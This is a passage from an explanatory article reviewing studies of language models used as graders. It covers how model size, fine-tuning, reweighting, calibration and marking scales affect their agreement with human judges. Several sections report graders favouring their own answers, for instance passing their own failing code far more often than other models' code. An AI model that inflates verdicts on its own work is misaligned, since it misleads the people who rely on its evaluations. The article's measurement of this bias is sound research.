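| Qwen2.5 72 billion | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8 billion | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70 billion | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
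| Gemma 2 9 billion | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27 billion | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

The rise is large for Qwen2.5, modest for Llama 3.1 and limited to mathematics for Gemma 2. But the larger models were mostly better graders overall. Across all mathematics pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 54% at 3 billion parameters to 92% at 72 billion.

Each percentage in the table is a plain average over the seven opponents, and the rates vary widely by opponent. On the multiple-choice questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model preferred its own wrong answer every time when the right one came from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but 20.7% of the time when it came from GPT-4o. The 3-billion-parameter model did so 43.0% of the time against Llama and 58.7% against GPT-4o, so the larger model was much less likely to make this mistake against GPT-4o.

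A large model usually gives a better answer than a model with 1 billion parameters, so a grader that judges by the general quality of the writing will be right on most pairs of their answers and wrong on the few where the weaker model is correct. Much of the rise with size may come from this shortcut, which would help any competent-looking answer, whichever model wrote it.

The substitution test removes some of this effect because the opponent stays the same. On the multiple-choice questions, Roytburg and colleagues still found that Qwen2.5's excess rose with each increase in model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. For Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the larger model had the higher excess on all three tasks, although the excess on mathematics stayed close to zero or negative. This is the best evidence that self-preference grows with size within a family.

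Written reasoning made the models less likely to support their own wrong answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it cut the mathematics figure from 56.9% to 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only from 71.0% to 56.2% for the 32-billion one. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess, and in the substitution test it raised the 7-billion model's excess on mathematics from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

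### Where the claim about larger models comes from

Chen, Wei and colleagues cite four earlier studies for the claim that self-preference is typically stronger in larger, more capable models. None of the four appears to have compared models of several sizes from one family against the same opponents. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, which differ in generation or developer as well as size. According to Chen, Wei and colleagues, that study and one by Tianle Li and colleagues tried only a few pairings of grader and opponent. In the other two, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues, different graders faced different opponents.

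The main finding of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was that the better a model could identify its own text, the more it preferred that text. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the study's summary comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and added substitute summaries from other models. Both models were 18 to 23 points less likely to support their own losing summary than another model's. These summaries therefore no longer provide evidence that models prefer their own writing, or that such a preference increases with size.

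Chen, Wei and colleagues tested model families at several sizes, and the raw share of verdicts in the grader's own favour rose steeply with size. For Qwen2.5 on mathematics, it went from 1.7% of all pairs at 3 billion parameters to 55.2% at 72 billion. Much of that increase reflects the larger models' better answers. Position bias probably contributes too, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever a grader picked a different winner after they swapped the answers. A small model that mostly chooses by position will produce many ties and few verdicts for itself, however strongly it favours its own writing.

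### Measurements from 2026

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had graders check answers against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text contains no commas. They measured how often a grader passed its own answer on a criterion the answer had failed, and divided this by the same rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

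| Models, from smaller to larger | Following instructions | Programming | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: 4, 12 and 27 billion | 1.03, 1.03, 1.08 | 1.54, 0.97, 1.03 | 1.16, 1.03, 1.10 |
| Qwen3: 4, 30 and 235 billion | 1.06, 1.05, 1.30 | 2.21, 1.08, 0.83 | 0.96, 1.06, 1.12 |
| Llama 4: Scout and Maverick | 1.05, 1.12 | 1.17, 1.34 | 0.80, 0.71 |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku and Sonnet | 1.15, 0.98 | 1.71, 1.78 | 0.90, 0.93 |

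The ratio does not consistently rise or fall with model size. In programming, where software could check every criterion, it fell sharply from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model but rose between the two Llama 4 models. Many of the differences for instruction following are within the margin of error. The medical column is the least informative about size, because the reference there was a majority vote of five large models, including the largest grader from each of these four families, so those graders were assessed partly against their own votes.

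A model with a high ratio can also make very few mistakes. When code failed a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark the test as passed if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model, yet 97% of its verdicts on the tests were correct.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two strong models give answers to 100 requests a score out of 10, and compared only answers with scores no more than 0.25 apart. They measured how often each of 20 graders chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer when it had written neither. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias either way.

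In that experiment, Gemma 3's preference for its own answers was slightly weaker at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion (0.152 against 0.181). Three Llama models scored −0.001 at 3 billion parameters, −0.060 at 8 billion and −0.151 at 70 billion, where a negative score means a bias against their own answers. This apparent trend may not be an effect of size, because the models come from three different releases. The smallest also chose its own answer in both orders on only 0.7% of pairs, so its score near zero reflects an almost complete lack of stable verdicts rather than fairness.

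The newest models in these comparisons did favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it, and all eight models showed the bias. The study used a more capable and a less capable model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, but the pooled result doesn't show whether the more capable models were more biased. The two Google models also come from different generations, as do the two Alibaba models.

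### Telling the grader who wrote the text

A grader can favour its own text even when it isn't told who wrote it, perhaps because it writes and marks by the same standards. A label naming the author is a separate influence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the label's effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by removing writing style. Ten models repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

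Without labels, most models gave their own selections higher scores. The researchers then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how generously each model marked, and left out two graders that gave nearly everything the same score. The average advantage for a model's own selections fell to 0.003 points.

Next, they labelled selections as either the grader's "own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "another" label, and the true source made no detectable difference. Compared with their scores without labels, six of the ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another" label.

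Two of the graders belonged to the Qwen3.6 family. The gap between labels was 0.62 of a point for the commercial Plus model, whose size is secret, and 0.65 for an open model with 35 billion parameters. These similar gaps give no sign that the effect depends on size, though one pair of models is little evidence.

In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

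When Ansari and colleagues instead gave the real name of the model that had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 of a position. Model names carry reputations, and a model may not recognise its own name in a list, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Leaving authorship out of the prompt avoids the effects of both kinds of label.

### Fewer wrong verdicts, but a stronger lean

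Many of the contradictory findings about model size come from confusing a rate with a count. The rate is how often a model favours its own answer when that answer is worse. The count is the number of times this happens, so it also depends on how often the model's answer is worse, which declines as models improve.

The multiple-choice results from Roytburg and colleagues give a rough estimate of both for Qwen2.5. In the table, the expected number of wrong verdicts is the number of losing answers multiplied by the average probability the model gave them. The last column estimates how many of those verdicts were due to authorship. It is the number of losing answers multiplied by the excess over the substitutes.

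| Qwen2.5 parameters | Own answer wrong, rival's right | Probability given to own answer | Expected wrong verdicts for itself | Of these, due to authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 173 | 53.9% | 93 | 5 |
| 7 billion | 111 | 52.8% | 59 | 11 |
| 14 billion | 70 | 60.0% | 42 | 9 |
| 32 billion | 66 | 67.6% | 45 | 11 |
| 72 billion | 50 | 62.0% | 31 | 10 |

The expected number of wrong verdicts in a model's own favour falls by two thirds from the smallest model to the largest. The number of these due to authorship roughly doubles between 3 and 7 billion parameters and then stays about level, so their share of the total grows from about 5% to 31%.

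The larger model is still the better grader when the only aim is to find out which answer is right. But an unrelated model should do the grading when the larger model is being ranked against close rivals, because even a few errors in the same direction can change the order.

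## Training or calibrating a small grader instead of using a larger one

Using a larger model is one way to bring a grader's verdicts closer to people's. Someone who has human-marked answers can also train the small model on them, or correct its output without changing the model. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family in *JudgeProfile*, so the gains can be compared with those from using a larger model.

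They gathered 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 models choose the better answer in each pair. For the training experiments, they dropped the pairs without a clear winner, trained on three quarters of the rest and tested on the other 11,765. The table shows how often each Qwen3.5 model matched the reference label before any training. The last column covers only the pairs that people had labelled and is calculated from the results for individual datasets.

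| Qwen3.5 parameters | All test pairs | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 47.9% | 47% |
| 2 billion | 59.3% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 63.8% | 57% |
| 9 billion | 66.7% | 61% |
| 27 billion | 70.8% | 66% |
| 122 billion (mixture-of-experts) | 69.0% | 63% |
| 397 billion (mixture-of-experts) | 69.1% | 63% |

Humans labeled nine of the datasets, which contain about two thirds of the test pairs. AI models labeled two others, and the labels for the remaining six come from benchmarks with their own criteria for the right choice.

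Agreement peaks at 27 billion parameters. The two largest models use only 10 and 17 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 27-billion model. Cao and colleagues also used judgements from the 27-billion model to screen the pairs, which may have favoured it.

One dataset distorts the figures for the 4-billion-parameter model. On 1,000 pairs of summaries, the model matched the human choice only 33.7% of the time, while random choice would score 50%. It must often have returned a tie, given an unreadable answer or chosen the summary that people liked less. This dataset accounts for 2.8 points of the 7.0-point gap between the 4- and 27-billion models.

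### Fine-tuning on reference labels

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. For each pair of answers, the program measures the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. It repeats this for thousands of pairs. Cao and colleagues used LoRA, a version that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They trained on each dataset separately.

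| | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.79% | 66.74% | 70.79% |
| Fine-tuned on 256 labels per dataset | 65.70% | 66.43% | 70.96% |
| Fine-tuned on all labels | 72.94% | 73.50% | 75.65% |

When trained on all the labels, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 27-billion-parameter model without this training. Training also helped the larger model, but less, so the gap between the two shrank from 7.0 points to 2.7. Training the larger model on the labels still gives the best result.

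The full training set had 35,156 labels. With 256 labels per dataset, or 4,352 in total, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points, the 27-billion-parameter model hardly changed and the 9-billion-parameter model got slightly worse. Llama 4 Scout lost 2.1 points. Cao and colleagues ran each of these experiments once, so changes of a fraction of a point may be due to chance.

The test pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs. A grader can improve by learning what one group of annotators tends to like, but this may not help with another group.

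### Weighting separate judgements

Cao and colleagues' alternative to fine-tuning, which they call reweighting, leaves the model unchanged. It works in three steps:

1. The grader compares the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, one at a time and in both orders. An attribute counts as +1 if the grader picks answer A both times, −1 if it picks B both times and 0 otherwise.
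2. A logistic regression finds the weight for each attribute that best predicts the reference labels in the training set.
3. For a new pair, the program multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means that A wins.

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for correctness, 0.5 for conciseness and −0.3 for level of detail (invented numbers). The grader gives contradictory verdicts on correctness (0), rates A as more concise (1) and rates B as more detailed (−1). The weighted sum is 0 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.8, which the logistic function converts to a 69% probability that A is the better answer.

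The method assumes that graders largely agree on a text's qualities but weight them differently. There is some evidence for this, since two graders that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. However, that figure excludes most comparisons, because at least one grader's verdict changed after the swap. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

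| | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted with 256 labels per dataset | 67.78% | 70.80% | 72.46% |
| Reweighted with all labels | 69.49% | 71.58% | 74.29% |
| Reweighted with six attributes, all labels | 68.58% | 70.94% | 73.26% |
| Six attributes listed in the prompt | 66.83% | 68.14% | 73.33% |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning at every model size when there were few labels, probably because it has only 87 weights to learn, but fine-tuning did better with all the labels. On the human-labelled pairs alone, reweighting with all the labels raised the 4-billion-parameter model's agreement from 57% to 65%, about the same as the unadapted 27-billion-parameter model. Much of that gain came from the summaries, where agreement rose from 33.7% to 61.1%.

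Reweighting makes it possible to use a smaller model, but it takes a lot of computation. Comparing 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls for each pair. The six-attribute version still takes twelve, and twelve calls to a 4-billion-parameter model need more computation than one call to a 27-billion-parameter model, unless the software can reuse work between calls. The larger model also agrees with the labels more often (70.8% against 68.6%). A fine-tuned model needs only one call per pair, so it is better for users with enough labels and many pairs to judge.

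Changing the weights also made some verdicts worse. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, agreement fell from 81.2% to 66.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 88.3% to 79.2% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Adding up weighted scores for stylistic and general qualities evidently works less well than working out which answer is right.

Reweighting could not make the smallest graders reliable either. When comparing attributes, the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. They chose the same answer after the order was swapped in only 16.5% and 10.6% of comparisons, which gave the regression little usable information. The results for single datasets imply that reweighting brought the two models to about 57% and 61%, still below the unadapted 4-billion-parameter model.

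For the last row of the table, Cao and colleagues listed the six attributes with the largest weights as criteria in the prompt, so each pair needed only one call. This raised the 27-billion-parameter model's agreement by 2.5 points, as much as reweighting the same six attributes did. The two smaller models gained less from the list than from reweighting.

### Training Qwen2.5 to resist bias

Training can also target systematic errors. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of twelve biases from pairs of answers that people had already judged. For most biases, they had a language model rewrite both answers so that the worse one gained a misleading feature, such as a confident tone, tidy formatting or an impressive citation, and the better one lost it. For the others, they swapped the order of the answers or added a claim that 90% of people preferred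 the worse one.

Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

bias sensitivity = pairs right before the change and wrong after it / pairs right before the change

If a grader gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and 20 of those 80 wrong after the change, its rate is 25%. Excluding the pairs it originally got wrong helps separate bias from lack of ability.

The researchers then generated extra wrong answers with the misleading features and trained two kinds of grader on them. A *verdict grader* writes out some reasoning and a choice. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct choice. A *score grader* gives each answer only a number. They trained it to score the better answer above all the worse ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

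| Grader | Right on original pairs | Right on altered pairs | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Verdict, trained without biased examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Verdict, trained with biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Score, trained without biased examples | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Score, trained with biased examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

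Training with biased examples cut the sensitivity of both kinds of grader by more than half. It made the verdict grader about as resistant to bias as Anthropic's much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a rate of 10.2%. Training barely changed the verdict grader's accuracy on the original pairs, which was 72.1% afterward, compared with 83.9% for Claude.

Both trained graders did better on the altered pairs than on the originals, which is suspicious because the alterations were meant to mislead them. In both the training examples and the test, the answer with the misleading feature was always the worse one, so the graders may have learned to mark down confident or well-formatted answers. That would be a new bias against good answers with those features. The test can't detect it because it has no pairs in which the better answer gains the feature.

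Zhou and colleagues gave the same bias training to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both verdict graders and score graders, on original and altered pairs. Bias sensitivity fell noticeably with size among the verdict graders but stayed low and nearly flat among the score graders. A small score grader can therefore be about as resistant to these twelve biases as a large one, although it will make more ordinary mistakes. Because every model had the bias training, the result doesn't show how size affects bias in models without it.

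### Small models trained to decide without writing

A *decision model* is a language model trained to answer a fixed type of question, such as a choice between two options, with probabilities instead of text. It reads its input once and writes no reasoning, so it is fast and cheap to run. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 of these models as graders. One of them, Kev-4B, is adapted from the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3.5. Its training data included classification tasks, rules and consumer complaints, but no human preferences between answers.

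Adding parameters did little for Kev beyond the smallest size. The 0.8-billion-parameter version had near-chance accuracy. Going from 4 to 9 billion parameters added 0 to 3 points of accuracy, and the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places stayed at 38% to 39%.

Two other families of decision models gained more from size. The table shows Perplexity's models at 4.5 and 27 billion parameters and Cloudflare's at 9 and 27 billion.

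| Test | Perplexity 4.5 billion | Perplexity 27 billion | Cloudflare 9 billion | Cloudflare 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 70.0% | 81.1% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| LLMBar | 75.2% | 87.1% | 70.4% | 64.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (best of four) | 64.3% | 76.3% | 60.3% | 73.7% |
| RM-Bench | 79.0% | 81.9% | 75.0% | 81.9% |
| MT-Bench | 83.4% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 85.0% |

On MT-Bench, the only one of these tests that uses ordinary human preferences, the larger models gained just 2 or 3 points. Cloudflare's larger model did worse than the smaller one on LLMBar, but only when it compared the answers directly. When the researcher instead asked it a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer, it scored higher than the smaller one, at 81.1% against 78.5%.

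Kev-4B was right on 66.6% of JudgeBench pairs. The ordinary Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 65.6% when it answered at once and 84.0% when it reasoned first, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%). Subramanian concludes that Kev-4B's weakness on questions of correctness comes mainly from its lack of reasoning, not its size. But size also seems to help, since the larger Perplexity model gained 11 points on the same test without reasoning. When it reasoned first, the ordinary Qwen3.5 model typically took 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

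A large model can also do the difficult part, answering the question, and leave the checking to a small model. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each JudgeBench question, and Kev-4B then judged whether each candidate's final answer matched it. Kev-4B's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. One reference answer can be used to check any number of candidates, so this method works best when a user has many answers to the same question to grade. It won't help much with an essay or a summary, which has no single correct answer to match.

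### Correcting marks with human-marked essays

Harshness is easier to fix than poor judgement, because the correction needs no access to the model. A school can work out the correction by having its teachers mark a sample of essays, called anchor essays, and comparing their marks with the grader's. Sunkavalli tested several such corrections on the twelve graders whose severity differed widely on the Portuguese essays. Before correction, the graders' typical error averaged 191 points out of 1,000.

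The simplest correction adds the same number of points to every mark to remove the grader's offset. With 100 anchor essays, this lowered the average error to 160 points. The error was 162 with 30 essays and 167 with 10.

Ten essays did nearly as well as a hundred because the remaining error comes mostly from individual essays, not from a badly estimated offset. If the error would be *e* with a perfectly known offset, then an offset estimated from *n* essays should give an error of about

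*e* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With *e* at 160, this predicts 168 for ten essays, 163 for thirty and 161 for a hundred, very close to the actual results.

A linear correction also multiplies the marks, which changes their spread. Suppose the teachers' marks average 600 with a spread of 180, and the grader's average 463 with a spread of 135 and correlate with the teachers' at 0.52. The averages are invented, but the rest roughly matches Claude Haiku 4.5. An essay to which the grader gave 400 would get these marks:

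| Correction | Calculation | New mark |
|---|---|---|
| Offset only | 400 + 137 | 537 |
| Line with the smallest squared error | 600 + 0.69 × (400 − 463) | 556 |
| Line that matches the teachers' spread | 600 + 1.33 × (400 − 463) | 516 |

The line with the smallest squared error pulls marks towards the average, because a grader that agrees only moderately with teachers will often be wrong about extreme essays. The line's slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, here 0.52 × 180 / 135, or 0.69.

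Sunkavalli's linear correction reduced the average error to 154 points. This is the expected result, since the error of such a correction is 180 × √(1 − *r*²) and the graders' average correlation *r* was about 0.515. A third method, which gave each essay the human mark at the same rank in the distribution, left an error of 178 points. Any method that restores the full human spread at this correlation would have an error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − *r*)), or 177 points, however many anchor essays it used. The error can therefore be explained without overfitting to the anchor sample, which is Sunkavalli's explanation.

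A school therefore has to choose between minimizing the average error and matching the spread of teachers' marks. The correction with the smallest average error would make the spread about half as wide as the teachers', so few students would get very high or very low marks. With a correction that restores the spread, the usual number of students would get top marks, but they would often be the wrong students.

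Shifting or stretching the marks doesn't change the order of the essays, so the disagreement specific to each grader remained. Even after an offset correction based on 100 anchor essays, Nova Lite put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the 600-point pass mark, mostly by passing essays that should have failed.

Still, calibrating Haiku by removing its offset cuts error on these essays by about 50 points, while switching to the more expensive Opus 4.5 without correcting its scores cuts error by only 6.

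The correction has to be measured again for each new model version. When Sunkavalli calibrated Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays, the false drop of 133 points between them disappeared on average, although a single school could still expect to be off by about 7 points. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions usually detected four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

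### Prompts and marking scales

A user can also change the prompt or the marking scale, which costs almost nothing. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. They tested each model with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, then compared the ratings with human averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

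Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average bias on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made almost no difference for sentiment, where agreement with people was already very high. Changing only the scale could shift the bias by up to 0.93 points. The graders rated toxicity too high on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because they treated its midpoint as "neutral".

In a second task, the same models checked answers to difficult questions against the correct answer. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this figure is somewhat circular because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the graders' own verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the configurations agreed. With more detailed prompts, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of errors in which a grader accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models could change that share by up to 56.1 points, and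 the choice of model mattered more than any other choice in both tasks.

The evidence on which scale is best is contradictory. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors with the finer scales, 0 to 1 in decimals and 0 to 100, than with the two seven-point scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the best agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and the worst on 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between. Their twelve human raters used the same three scales as the six models, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters used only 1 to 7 and the researchers converted the models' ratings. Only the design used by Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore includes changes in how people use a scale.

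The best scale also varied by task in Li and colleagues' experiment. On open-ended tasks such as rating summaries, the same model could give noticeably different marks on different scales, even after conversion to a common range. This effect was strongest in the smaller or less capable models. A school that changes its marking scale should therefore measure the grader's offset again instead of converting the old offset to the new scale.

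## What pooled studies say about size

Most of the experiments described so far test a few models on a few collections of texts, so their results may depend on the texts, the prompts or chance. Combining many studies averages out some of these effects, but it can also mix up causes that a comparison within one family keeps separate.

Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies of essay scoring from January 2022 to August 2025 and decided not to average the results. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and it varied almost as much within some studies as between them. In one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. Some researchers reported only their best result, while others gave an average or a range.

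GPT-4 usually agreed with people better than the older GPT-3.5 did, and this is the only pattern that might involve size. Li and colleagues did not analyse results by parameter count, and they had little data for doing so. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen models together accounted for 16 uses. They suggested that a future analysis should use only standard collections of essays, where the task and the students stay the same.

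### A regression on 890 short-answer results

In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) pooled 890 QWK values for short-answer scoring from eight studies that all used the same ten questions. The questions come from a competition dataset called ASAP-SAS, and schoolchildren answer them in a few sentences about science or about a text they have read. Each value is for one model, trained or prompted in one way, marking the answers to one question.

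A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result while the others stay constant. QWK cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.05 is harder to achieve at 0.90 than at 0.40. Hardy therefore used a transformed value that stretches the top of the scale:

*y* = ½ × ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK))

In simplified form, the regression is

*y* = *a* × log(size) + *b* × generator + *c* × reading + *d* × human agreement + tokenizer terms + adjustments

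"Generator" is 1 for models that write text and 0 for other models. "Reading" is 1 for questions that depend on interpreting a text. "Human agreement" is the transformed QWK between human raters on the same question. The tokenizer terms cover tokenizer type and vocabulary size. The adjustments allow each model, study and training method to do better or worse on a given question than the other terms predict. They are needed because the 890 results are not independent, and a single study supplied 360 of them.

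In the Bayesian version of the regression, the coefficient on size, *a*, is 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.10. To interpret it, we need to know the base of the logarithm. Hardy's summary of the data lists BERT, a Google model with about 110 million parameters, at −0.96. That is the base-10 logarithm of 0.11 billion, so on this scale the coefficient gives the effect of a tenfold increase in size. The change in QWK depends on the starting point:

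| QWK before | QWK with a model ten times larger | Range implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

These gains are modest, and Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of the coefficients, not their magnitude. The coefficients also don't reliably predict the effect of a particular increase in size within a family. For Llama 3.1 marking essays, the coefficient would predict a rise in QWK of about 0.05 from 8 to 70 billion parameters and a further 0.04 from 70 to 405 billion. QWK rose by 0.14 on average and then fell by 0.05.

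Even the direction is uncertain, since the coefficient ranges from −0.07 to 0.07 across six simpler versions of the regression with different adjustments. Hardy also repeated the analysis without two studies whose data showed signs of errors. In one of them, the results for one question looked as if the researchers had compared marks with labels belonging to other answers. With the remaining 490 results, the coefficient was between 0.00 and −0.01.

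The study with 360 results was one of the two excluded. It compared six models, four of which (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and PaLM 2) have no published size, so their positions on the size scale are guesses. The benefit of size in the main analysis therefore depends heavily on a study whose data and parameter counts are doubtful.

### Encoders and text generators

Hardy found that the type of model had a much larger effect. An *encoder*, such as BERT, represents each token using the tokens on both sides of it. It doesn't write an answer, so researchers usually add a small component that turns its internal numbers into a mark, then train the two together on answers that people have marked. A *decoder*, such as GPT, Llama, Qwen or Claude, generates text and represents each token using only the tokens before it.

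The coefficient for text generators is −0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to −0.14. It is on a transformed scale, so it would equal a difference in QWK only for an encoder that started at zero, although Hardy describes it as a deficit of 0.37 in agreement. If an encoder had a QWK of 0.75, the corresponding text generator would have about 0.52, a deficit of 0.23. If we took this coefficient and the one for size at face value, it would take more than six tenfold increases in size to make up the difference.

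But the encoders and text generators were also trained differently. According to the breakdown of the eight studies, all 320 encoder results came from models fully fine-tuned on marked answers. Of the 570 text-generator results, 80 came from models trained with LoRA and 490 from models that were only prompted. Because the two types of model shared no training method, the regression can separate the effect of architecture from that of training only through its statistical assumptions. Much of the deficit could come from asking a model to follow a scoring guide instead of training it on hundreds of marked answers to the same question.

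Size has a similar problem, known as *confounding*. Larger models from different developers often also have newer training data and more elaborate post-training, and the regression's estimate for size can include the effects of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year's models are four times larger than the last year's and that their QWK is 0.05 higher purely because of better post-training. A regression on size alone would show a gain of about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in size, even if adding parameters did nothing. If newer models were smaller instead, the same improvement in post-training would make greater size look harmful.

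Comparisons within a family and generation would avoid much of this, but Hardy's data include very few such comparisons for text generators. Nearly all the Llama results appear to come from models with about 8 billion parameters, and the GPT models belong to different generations. A buyer therefore can't use the coefficient of 0.06 to predict what the next size up in a family would add.

### Questions that are easy for people

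Hardy also checked whether models had trouble with the same questions as human raters. The coefficient on human agreement was 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. It would be close to 1 if every gain in human agreement came with an equal gain for models on the transformed scale. The results rule out a relationship that strong, but with only ten questions, a weaker one is still possible.

For Question 7, students read a story and had to name one trait of a character called Rose, with a supporting detail. Human raters agreed on this question more than on any other, with a QWK of 0.968, while GPT-4 reached only 0.495. Some students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping". Models often accepted these as traits, though people could easily see that the first was a passing emotion and the second an action. In small trials, Hardy gave the models the full story and more detailed instructions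 and asked them to reason, but this helped little.

High agreement among human graders therefore doesn't mean that a model can safely grade a question. Models agreed less with humans on reading questions in general, with a coefficient of −0.21. This would lower a QWK of 0.70 to about 0.57, and three tenfold increases in model size would not make up the difference.

### Thirteen graders in 2024

Studies that test many graders on the same texts avoid the differences that arise between separate studies, and some include several sizes of one model family. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs. The graders marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using lists of accepted answers. The researchers chose this task because people rarely disagree on it; human agreement was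 0.96 on Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

The last column shows how much more often each Llama grader marked an answer correct than people did, averaged over the nine models and calculated from the published scores.

| Grader | Scott's π | Excess marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.47 | 15 points |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.75 | 5 points |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.69 | 10 points |
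| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.60 | 13 points |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.88 | 3 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.78 | 3 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.88 | 1 point |

In Llama 3 and 3.1, the larger model agreed better with people and was less lenient. In Llama 2, the middle model did best on both measures. Generation also mattered, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model agreed with people better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At 8 billion parameters, going from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised agreement by 0.18.

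Thakur and colleagues concluded that models tend to mark answers "correct" when in doubt and that small models do so more, but their estimates don't show the second pattern within families. When a grader failed to judge an answer properly, the estimated chance that it marked the answer "correct" was 0.82 for both Llama 3.1 models. For Llama 2, it was 0.87 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger Llama 3.1 model was less lenient overall because it failed to judge answers properly less often.

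Size mattered even less for ranking the nine models. A program that only checked whether the response contained an accepted answer produced a ranking that correlated with the human ranking at 0.99, compared with 0.93 and 0.94 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models.

### Fifty-four graders and a test of human-likeness

Han and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Judge's Verdict*. They had 54 models mark 1,994 answers that three experts had also marked. To pass, a grader needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average mark, which 36 graders achieved. The researchers then added each grader to the group of three experts and calculated kappa for every pair. Their *z-score* is

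*z* = (grader's average kappa with the experts − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

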